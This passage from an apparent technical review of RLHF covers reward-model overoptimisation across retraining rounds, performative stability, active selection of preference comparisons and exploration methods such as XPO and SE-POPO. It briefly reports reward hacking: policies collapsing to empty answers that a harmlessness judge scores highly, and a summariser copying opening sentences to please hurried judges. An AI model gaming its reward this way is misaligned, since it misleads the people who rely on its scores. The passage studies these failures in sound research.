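Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty so weak that a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

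The experiment compared ways of combining the comparisons from different rounds, ways of combining the reward models, and starting points for the policy in each round.

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Highest gold scores, especially from 50 to 200 nats |
| | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total fixed | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
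| | Newest round only | Much better than round one, but worse than pooling |
| Reward models | Newest model only | About as good as combining models when the models are small |
| | Average the scores of all models | Little gain with small models, but close to pooling by round four with larger ones |
| | Use the lowest score from any model | Also close to pooling by round four with larger models |
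| | Average the models' weights | Similar to averaging their scores |
| Policy's starting point | Original starting policy | Most reliable |
| | Blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved on average, but did not rescue badly overoptimised runs |
| | Previous round's final policy | Did not recover from overoptimisation |

Fresh labels clearly helped. In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence under all three ways of combining the comparisons, as long as each round began from the original policy. (These divergences are not comparable with the 10 nats of best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence for the same improvement.)

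The best evidence about the cause comes from the option that used only the newest comparisons. Its fourth reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, as the first did, and the policy started from the same place and trained for the same number of steps. The main difference was which policy had written the responses. When a policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, the judge sees those responses and marks them down, and the next reward model learns from the correction. Responses that the reward model underrates aren't corrected this way if the policy never produces them.

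Pooling did even better, but it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all four rounds and kept the total fixed, most of that advantage disappeared. So pooling seems to help mostly by supplying more comparisons, and less by preserving old ones. A single round provided only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000, although the two studies used different models and training settings.

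Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. In one pair of tests, both versions sampled comparisons from all rounds and differed only in the policy's starting point. The version that returned to the original policy improved every round. The version that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. Low variety also makes the data less useful, because comparing two responses cannot expose a flaw they share.

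This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, which also has each round continue from the last. They imagined splitting a fixed distance into short steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran a full course of training in every round. A policy stopped before it overoptimised might be a good place to continue from, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who does not reset the policy. Resetting has a drawback too, because it limits how far the policy can improve over several rounds.

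The smaller gains after the third round fit Gao and colleagues' prediction of diminishing returns. Average scores also did not show some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of learned rewards with that of gold rewards. In every round, the two diverged again once the policy had changed enough, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to large chatbots. Larger reward models made several options work better, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that such models are less prone to overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 experiments used larger models but ran for only one round.

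Repair may also be harder with people than with a gold reward model, because the policy might change people's standards, while the gold model stays fixed. The study therefore isolates the statistical problem from the problem of incentives. It also excludes judges who reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose a response that only appears to match what they want, and fresh labels from the same people would repeat the mistake.

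### When retraining settles on the wrong model

Labelling the newest policy's responses fixes the reward model for that policy, but the fixed model is then used to train another policy, which produces different responses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of such loops, in which using a model changes the data it has to predict. Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to repeated rounds of reward learning.

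Let D(θ) be the pairs of responses written by a policy trained on the reward model with parameters θ. A reward model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself:

θ_stable = the θ with the lowest loss on D(θ_stable)

Another round of retraining would leave it unchanged. A reward model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that *it* would bring about:

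θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest loss on D(θ)

The test for stability and each round of retraining hold the policy's responses constant while comparing reward models, whereas the test for optimality lets the responses change with the reward model.

The chatbot with three possible lengths shows how the two can differ. Suppose it now gets a question for which people like a quick answer or a full explanation but nothing in between, so the true rewards for one, two and three paragraphs are 1, 0 and 3. The reward model is still a single slope, and suppose each trained policy writes the two highest-scoring lengths equally often.

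If the first policy writes answers of one or two paragraphs, people prefer the shorter answer 73% of the time and the reward model's fitted slope is −1. The next policy also writes one or two paragraphs and people judge its answers the same way, so the slope stays at −1 and the reward model's predictions match every new batch of labels.

A slope of 3 would also be stable. With it, the policy writes answers of two or three paragraphs, and people prefer the longer one 95% of the time, as the reward model predicts. The model's loss on pairs that differ in length is 0.19, compared with 0.58 for the slope of −1, and the average true reward of the policy's answers is 1.5 instead of 0.5. But retraining never reaches this slope, because no policy along the way writes three paragraphs. A poor stable model looks like a success to the developers, since the new labels agree with it and further rounds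 change nothing.

Performative optimality concerns how well a reward model predicts choices, and only indirectly how good the policy is. A reward model could have a very low loss because the policy trained on it produced bad answers that were easy to rank.

Retraining may also never settle. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0, a slope of 1 leads to answers of two or three paragraphs, which give a slope of −1. That slope leads to answers of one or two paragraphs, which give a slope of 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The example breaks that condition because moving the slope from just above zero to just below it changes which answers the policy writes. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement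 learning generally breaks it too, since a slightly different reward model can have a very different best policy.

Pooling the two sets of pairs would stop the swings in this example. The single slope fitted to both sets would be zero, which at least no longer pushes the policy towards an extreme. A more flexible reward model could learn from both sets that two paragraphs is best, which it could not learn from either set alone.

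## Does it help to let the model choose which comparisons people judge?

In the example of the three lengths, what the reward model learned depended on which pairs of answers people judged. Developers can pick those pairs at random, or they can use active learning, in which the model selects the pairs likely to improve it most. The aim is to need fewer comparisons, because collecting them takes so much of people's time. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calculates that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work.

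Letting the model choose comparisons has sometimes reduced the number of labels needed several-fold and has sometimes done no better than choosing at random. The benefit depends largely on how varied the candidate responses are and on whether the developer wants a good reward model or a good policy. These methods choose among responses that already exist, so they cannot find good behaviour that no policy has produced.

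### Three acquisition rules

The simplest rule uses predictive entropy. For each candidate pair, the reward model predicts the probability p that people will prefer the first response, and the learner computes

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 nats when p is 50%, 0.58 when it is 73% and 0.37 when it is 88%. The learner sends the judge the pair with the highest entropy, which is the pair whose winner it predicts with the least confidence.

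But a model can predict 50% for two reasons. People may really be split, in which case one more vote reveals little, or the model may not have learned what they prefer. In the data that Gleave and Irving used, real disagreement varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure gaps in what the model had learned.

An ensemble can help tell these causes apart. The developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, often on different samples of the comparisons. If five models all predict 50%, people are probably split. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The learner selects the pair with the largest variance for people to judge.

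D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It suits a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of paragraphs or the values in a language model's last layer. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of one Bradley-Terry comparison, which measures how much a single vote narrows down the weights:

I = p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

Δφ is the list of differences between the two responses' features, and Δφ Δφᵀ is the matrix of products of those differences. With only one feature, the matrix is the difference squared. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, and Δφ Δφᵀ grows as the responses become less alike.

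The most informative pair is therefore not always the closest one. If each extra paragraph adds 1 to the reward, the information from a comparison is 0.20 when the responses differ by one paragraph, 0.42 for two and 0.28 for four. It peaks at a difference of about 2.4 paragraphs, where people pick the longer answer 92% of the time. With several features, a pair can be even more informative if its responses differ in many ways whose effects on the reward balance out.

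Information from separate comparisons adds up, and D-optimal design picks the pair of answers that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix. A larger determinant means the plausible weights occupy a smaller volume. Suppose the comparisons so far give 10 units of information about the effect of length and 1 unit about the effect of a warning, so the determinant is 10. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer in a pair, comparing answers that differ only by one paragraph would raise the determinant to 10.25. Comparing answers that differ only in a warning would raise it to 12.5, so D-optimal design picks that pair.

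The calculation needs p, which depends on the weights the learner is trying to find, so the learner has to use its current estimate of those weights. Liu and colleagues say that researchers have not fully studied how well this approximation works for deep networks. They also describe methods that choose which judge to ask, since a more reliable judge's vote carries more information.

### Errors that every version of the model shares

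All three rules estimate uncertainty from the model being trained, so they can miss errors where that estimate is low. In the earlier example, answers of one, two and three paragraphs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. If an ensemble's hundred linear reward models are each fitted to a different large sample of votes on one- and two-paragraph answers, they will all have slopes close to 1.

The learner must now choose between asking people to compare a one-paragraph answer with a two-paragraph answer and asking them to compare a two-paragraph answer with a three-paragraph answer. For both pairs, the models barely disagree and predict that the longer answer will win 73% of the time, so the entropy is the same. Both pairs also differ by one paragraph, so the Fisher information is the same. Yet the reward model is right about one pair and badly wrong about the other.

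More flexible networks could make different predictions about three-paragraph answers, but only if they generalise in different ways. Language reward models usually start from the same pretrained network, which makes them alike. Gleave and Irving suspected that a reward model needs fewer labels when it can stay close to the pretrained network, but that this also leaves little difference between the members of an ensemble. They suggested training several smaller language models from scratch instead.

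### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and also tried using an ensemble to choose which clips people compared. Gleave and Irving report that this saved labels in around three quarters of the tasks and that the results varied a lot between tasks.

Gleave and Irving tried similar methods on language. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on only 4,096 of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. To choose each comparison, they drew 16 pairs at random and took the one that an acquisition rule ranked highest. They tested entropy, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling that uses the scores of one randomly chosen ensemble member. Over five runs of each, no rule did significantly better than random selection.

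To find out why, they trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it as the judge. This gave them the true probability of each choice, so they could measure an ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Yet its predictions were well calibrated on average, so a reward model's overall confidence can apparently be right even when its uncertainty is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. They cautioned that their pool contained only existing pairs, and that new ones might have been more informative.

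Even when a rule finds real errors in the reward model, those errors may not matter to the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and argued that it explains why queries that seem informative often help the agent so little. Suppose a chatbot has stopped writing full-page answers, but old ones remain in the pool and the reward models disagree about them most. Votes on those answers would make the reward model more accurate on average without helping the chatbot choose between the short answers it now writes.

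Hu and colleagues chose queries to suit the current policy and changed how the agent reuses its stored experience to match. They reported that the agent needed substantially less feedback and training experience. However, choosing queries this way gives the policy more influence over what people judge, so good behaviour that it has mistakenly stopped producing becomes harder to rediscover.

### Random pairs from the latest policy

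Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection on language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, and they collected the comparisons from the latest policy as it trained. DPO treats the policy's own change as a measure of reward:

r = β × log(new probability of the response / starting probability)

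β is a constant. The active method first kept the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable. It then took the pairs of responses to those prompts that had the largest gap in r. Automated judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5 models, labelled the pairs. The same judges then measured how often each trained policy beat its starting version.

Oh and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter policy, the version trained with random selection won 54.7% of comparisons against the starting version, and the one trained with active selection won 49.0%.

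Active selection was also about 20 times slower than random selection. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds instead of 9. This would matter less with human judges. At five minutes per comparison, a batch of 64 takes more than five hours, so three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile for any real saving in labels.

The best case for active selection in these experiments is that it prevented some policies from collapsing. Oh and colleagues tracked each policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a reward model called Beaver as the judge, accuracy fell by 9.55 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by 0.06 with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). One run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed would produce roughly the mean and standard deviation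 seen with random selection, so the difference may come from a single bad run.

In one collapse with this policy and judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%, presumably because empty answers score well on harmlessness.

Active selection did not reliably prevent collapse. With Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions and the weakest judge, active selection lost 9.42 points on average, while random selection gained 1.11. The spread for active selection was again very wide, at 18.90 points.

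Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and its second step nearly reverses the entropy rule, because it picks the pairs that the policy already separates most. The gap in r reflects how training has moved the policy so far, so at the start every gap is zero and carries no information about quality. Later, if r is higher by 2 for one response and the judge prefers that response, the resulting push on the gap is only 0.12, compared with 0.88 if the judge prefers the other. These experiments are good evidence against this method, but not much evidence about ensembles or D-optimal design.

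### Pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs with large gaps in estimated reward worked far better. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble of small networks attached to one frozen language model estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. An acquisition rule chose two responses, a large language model judged them, and the ensemble learned from the result before the next batch. The current reward model therefore influenced the data, but the policy did not.

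The team used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the untrained base model in percentage points. The chatbot's score is an average over four benchmarks.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
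| Double Thompson sampling | The best response under each of two random draws of the reward | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | The best response under one draw and the worst under another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the clearest winner on optimistic estimates | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Always one large and one small Qwen model, with no judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

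With either of the team's own selection rules, DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 chosen at random. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS was also ahead on mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions.

The rules that selected comparisons for uncertainty or for two good responses produced worse chatbots than random selection did. Melikidze and colleagues found that these rules often paired two strong answers, and they argue that such closely matched pairs give DPO a noisier signal than a strong answer paired with a weak one.

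DeltaQwen's result suggests that DPO benefits from the contrast between paired answers, however the developer obtains it. DeltaQwen uses no votes and no reward model. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, yet it produced the highest-scoring chatbot. A developer can apparently get much of the benefit without letting the learner choose the comparisons. But the reward model trained on DeltaQwen's data was the worst, and its chatbots scored much lower under two alternatives to DPO, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top. Random selection also did well under those alternatives when the dataset was large.

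Active selection helped less for training a reward model. DeltaUCB beat random selection by 6.1 points, and InfoMax beat it by 1.9, just under the 2 points the team required to call a difference significant.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) also looked for strong contrasts, but selected prompts instead of pairs. A separate reward model predicts p for many pairs of responses to each prompt. The prompt's preference variance is the average of (p − ½)² over those pairs. It is close to zero for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", because most responses are about equally good.

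The size of DPO's update from a prompt is provably at most the cube root of the prompt's preference variance times a factor that depends on the prompt and the policy. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore halves the upper limit. In experiments, training on the tenth of prompts with the highest variance beat training on all of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The theorem explains why DPO learns little from low-variance prompts, but it does not guarantee that DPO learns the right thing from high-variance ones, because the reward model used to predict the variance may be wrong.

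### Pairs that are hard to call

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend close comparisons. Their aim is a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a pool, so they stop asking about a pair once its winner is clear. For each pair, they compute

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

Suppose the estimated difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the winner is already known. The second range includes zero, so its winner is still unclear. Subtracting the size of each estimate from its margin of error gives remaining uncertainties of −0.5 and 0.4, so the learner selects the second pair. A rule based only on the margin of error would have selected the first.

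Zhao and Jun prove that letting the model choose the comparisons can save many labels. In their example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and the difference in reward is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A method that spreads its questions evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

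They tested the rule on Anthropic's human comparisons, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model and requesting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it predicted unseen choices more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Always picking the closest pair improved slowly at first but nearly caught up. In a synthetic test, however, picking the closest pair did much worse than every other method, including random selection, because the close pairs all tested the same feature and the learner got little information about the others.

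Zhao and Jun also checked whether the reward models could pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, tended to favour the picks made with the new rule, but some confidence intervals included zero.

A second algorithm in the same paper comes with a guarantee of correctness. To get it, the algorithm takes the unusual step of collecting new votes on every comparison it has chosen and fitting the final reward model only to those votes. This is necessary because the original votes influenced which comparisons it chose, and its confidence bound does not account for that. This step roughly doubles the number of labels, and the practical version that Zhao and Jun tested omits it.

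### Why the results differ

The candidate pool probably explains part of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from one policy, whose responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 models of very different sizes, so the pool contained strong contrasts for a rule to select. The teams also estimated the gaps differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used an ensemble trained on the judge's verdicts, while Oh and colleagues used how much the policy had changed since the start of training.

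What the labels are used for also matters. A single vote on a close pair is nearly random, but a linear reward model can combine many such votes because they all bear on the same few thousand weights. DPO adjusts a whole language model towards whichever response won, so a close pair will often push it the wrong way. This may be why close pairs suited Zhao and Jun's reward models while clear winners suited the DPO chatbots, although no experiment has yet tested both ways of choosing pairs under both kinds of training. Zhao and Jun also leave open how far a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy.

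The studies also measured success differently. Oh and colleagues measured win rates with the same judge that had labelled the training data, and the empty responses show how misleading that can be. Their benchmark scores are a better check, but they measure how well the policy has kept its general abilities more than what it has learned about preferences.

The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone, because their strongest system also differed from the single-round one in other ways. A fairer test of selection compares the strongest system with their continuous one that picked pairs at random. They put the savings from earlier active methods at twofold to fivefold, on a much narrower range of prompts.

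In all the 2026 experiments, the votes came from automated judges or stored datasets. This could favour close comparisons, because using a stored vote takes the same effort however hard the choice was, while a person given only close comparisons may slow down or start taking shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project with 60,000 comparisons in which the model learned to summarise articles by copying their opening sentences. The researchers on that project blamed time pressure, since a hurried judge can easily tell that a copied sentence is accurate.

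## How can a learner discover good behaviour that its reward model undervalues?

New votes correct the reward model about answers it overrates, but not about good answers that it underrates and the policy has stopped writing. To discover those, the learner has to write answers that it currently rates as second best.

### How an underestimate sustains itself

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving concise answers 10% of the time, and people would rate them 1 unit above long ones, but an unlucky early batch of votes leads the reward model to score them 1.4 units below. A chatbot has so many habits that this kind of bad luck will probably affect a few of them, though not most.

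The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

β is the weight on the penalty, written as λ in the earlier formula. If β is 0.2, an accurate reward model would raise the share of concise answers from 10% to 94%, but the mistaken one cuts it to about 0.01%.

The next batch of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so the chance that at least one of them is concise is

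1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 0.18

In the other 82% of cases, the new votes provide no information about concise answers. Even in the 18% where a concise answer appears, the batch usually contains only one, and that answer loses its vote 27% of the time although people generally prefer concise answers. The developers would need about 15,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one concise answer.

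Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can get stuck like this. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy and does nothing else to explore. In their example, which has only two possible responses, for any β below about 0.087 there is a starting policy from which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds if β is 0.01, and 36 billion if β is 0.005. The probability of getting stuck for this long does not shrink as β does.

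The starting policy in the proof gives the better response so little probability that it never appears. Such a policy has poor coverage. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the probability that any candidate policy gives a response and the probability that the starting policy gives it. If the starting policy writes a response once in 10,000 times and the best policy always writes it, the ratio for that response is 10,000.

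Sampling settings can further limit which responses the learner tries. When Asghari and colleagues gathered comparisons, they sampled each token (a word or part of a word) from the policy's five most probable options. A response that included a token ranked sixth or lower at any point could not appear until training changed the ranking.

### Optimism about what nobody has tried

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view its data allow, so it either earns a high reward or soon learns from the votes that the view was wrong. UCB1, the bandit algorithm described earlier, does this by adding a bonus to options it has tried less often. But a language model can't keep a useful count for each response, because it rarely writes the same long answer twice.

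Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds one term to DPO instead. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the starting policy writes another, and a judge compares them. The next policy π is the one that minimises

α Σ log π(s) − Σ log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

π₀ is the starting policy, w and l are the winner and loser of each comparison, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The sum containing σ is the ordinary DPO loss, which is small when the rewards implied by the policy predict the votes.

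The sum multiplied by α is the exploration bonus, taken over s, the responses that the starting policy has written so far. Minimising it shifts probability from the kinds of response that the starting policy usually writes to other responses. The constant α sets the bonus's weight relative to the votes, and in the proof α shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Setting α to zero gives almost ordinary online DPO.

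This counts as optimism because of a relation that holds for the best policy:

β log[π(s)/π₀(s)] = r(s) − V

V is the value the policy can reach on the prompt after the KL penalty. If the votes have determined r(s), a lower π(s) implies a higher V, so a policy that rarely writes the usual answers behaves as if better answers exist.

For example, suppose the starting policy almost never writes concise answers, and every comparison so far has been between two long ones. A policy that writes concise answers once in 10,000 times can fit those votes exactly as well as one that writes them half the time. The bonus favours the second policy, so judges soon see concise answers. If people dislike them, the DPO loss grows until it outweighs the bonus. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) adds a similar optimism term when fitting the reward, then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. It reports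 consistent gains on chat benchmarks for Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which is the coverage factor of the best possible sampling distribution rather than of the starting policy. If there are two possible responses, choosing between them by coin toss gives a factor of 2, even if the starting policy's factor is 10,000. The number of comparisons XPO needs grows with the smaller factor, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

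Nobody knows how large that factor is for a real chatbot. In the worst case it is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is 10^500 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 100-token response. It can be far smaller if the candidate policies resemble each other. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that the developer can find the minimum of the objective. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

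### When ordinary sampling is enough

Some theory suggests that a learner needs no bonus. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed a learner that uses its current reward estimate directly, drawing one response from the policy that is best under that estimate and another from the starting policy. They proved that its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Earlier results for general preferences, which used optimism, had regret growing with the square root. Between a thousand rounds and a million, the logarithm doubles while the square root rises 32-fold.

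The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy can change a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). The simulations use β = 1, which makes this factor about 2.7. A response with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 could then rise to at most 2.7 in 10,000, so the learner loses almost nothing by failing to discover it. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy might write the same response most of the time.

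The same factor multiplies their bound on regret, so the bound is uninformative when β is small. The result is therefore consistent with the failure that Xie and colleagues proved. A strong penalty makes exploration unnecessary by ruling out large changes in behaviour, including good ones. Developers who want a chatbot to move far from its starting policy cannot rely on a strong penalty, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a penalty weight of only 0.001.

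In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six possible actions, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses the same kind of greedy learner by the quality of its final decision, rather than by how well it recovers the whole of the best randomised policy.

### When the better answer always wins

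Exploration can produce a good response but teach the learner little if that response is compared with one that is too weak. Against a response worth 0, a response worth 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one worth 6 wins 99.8%. Telling those two rates apart takes thousands of votes. If the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen votes are usually enough to identify it.

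This is why the number of comparisons needed for learning can grow very quickly with R, the difference in reward between the best and worst responses. Ignoring smaller factors, the number in XPO's guarantee grows with exp(4R), so raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 9 million. Xie and colleagues thought that some exponential growth was intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that this exponential scaling can be avoided. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about R stages. In each stage, every new response is compared with one from a fixed opponent policy, and the bonus rewards a high predicted chance of beating that opponent instead of a high predicted reward. The policy learned in that stage then becomes the next opponent.

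Even a weak opponent is useful at first. If the best response beats it almost every time, the learner can still find a response that wins well over half the time, which must be better than the opponent by a fair margin. After enough stages, the opponent is close to the best response, and the votes become informative about small differences. The number of comparisons in the guarantee still grows steeply, with the seventh power of R, so raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 78,000. The main theorem also assumes that a weighted sum of known features gives the probability of each choice.

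The two teams disagree about which policy should generate the second response. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when β is small. Chen and colleagues object that the starting policy soon loses every comparison. In their test with DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% after three rounds, against 89.4% when the starting policy generated one of them. In the mixed setup, the reward distribution barely changed between the second and third rounds. SE-POPO compromises by changing which policy generates the second response as training proceeds.

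Chen and colleagues also compared the algorithms on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a reward model as the judge during training.

| Measure | DPO without a bonus | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on prompts like the training prompts, same judge | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, same judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 score, different judge, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
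| MT-Bench score, different judge | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

The bonus improved scores from the training judge by about one point or less. It helped more under AlpacaEval 2.0's own scoring, although Chen and colleagues consider results from a different judge a poor guide to how well an algorithm learns. The version of SE-POPO they tested left out part of the bonus, because computing it requires fresh responses during every update. Both bonuses also made answers about 4% longer. The bonus pushes probabilities down, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

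None of these scores shows whether the policy discovered anything it had rarely written before, because a policy that only got better at its usual kind of answer would also win more often. A direct test would be to plant a good but rare kind of response and count how many votes each algorithm needs to find it.

### Acting on a random guess about the reward

Thompson sampling explores without an added bonus because the learner acts on a reward function drawn at random from its posterior. The learner still tries, a few times, an option that is probably worse, and stops as evidence against it accumulates.

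Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, adapted the method to comparisons, which need two responses. For each prompt, their learner

1. draws 100 responses from a fixed language model, Gemini Nano;
2. draws a reward function from an approximate posterior and takes the response it scores highest;
3. draws another reward function and takes its favourite, repeating this if it picks the same response, and choosing at random if it keeps doing so;
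4. sends the pair to the judge, and refits the reward model after every 32 choices.

As in Asghari and colleagues' system, a set of small networks approximates the posterior. Each starts with different random weights, and training penalises it for moving away from them. That penalty acts as the prior and stops the networks from all converging on one answer where the votes provide little information.

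When a larger reward model simulated the judge, this method needed far fewer comparisons than random pairs to reach high win rates. It also beat a rule that picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, perhaps because that rule can use votes on responses already known to be poor. The same method did worse than random selection in later experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. But they trained reward models and DPO chatbots on the finished data, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of 100 responses.

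Drawing 100 candidates per prompt helps find rare behaviour. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should turn up about ten times among the candidates for 1,000 prompts, compared with 0.2 times in 1,000 random pairs. But the language model never changes, so the method cannot reach anything much rarer. An idea that comes up once in a million responses would appear about once in 10,000 prompts. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes a version that keeps several language models and picks one at random to write both responses. The random draw then changes what the system writes as well as which responses it selects.

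A wrong prior can undo much of this. In the earlier example, option A has a known approval rate of 50% and option B has a true rate of 60%. If the learner's prior for B is Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.2, a draw from this prior exceeds 0.5 only 2% of the time, so the learner takes about 50 rounds on average to try B once. It then needs around 30 votes on B, 60% of them approvals, before its estimate for B reaches 50%. A learner that compared only the means would never try B.

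An equally large error in B's favour does less damage. With a prior of Beta(8,2), the learner would try B in 98% of early rounds, and the votes would quickly lower the estimate if B were really worse than A. The worst case is a prior that rules out B's true rate. If the prior only allows rates below 0.5 for B, no draw ever favours B, so the learner never collects the votes that could correct its estimate. Counting the same votes twice, as described earlier, pushes a learner towards such unjustified certainty.

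*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies the problem for learners that get their prior from earlier tasks. With large language models, developers can't easily check the prior, since it consists of random weights and whatever the pretrained network makes easy to learn. If all the small networks undervalue a good but rare answer, no random draw will favour it.

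Asghari and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the 2024 experiments, combined uncertainty estimates with a policy that does change. They predict that a million choices under their method would match a billion in a single round. Their experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, and the prediction comes from fitting a curve to the win rates:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve approaches 100% for any a and any positive b, so it cannot describe a learner that stops improving because it has never produced some better kind of answer.

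### Collecting behaviour before asking for votes

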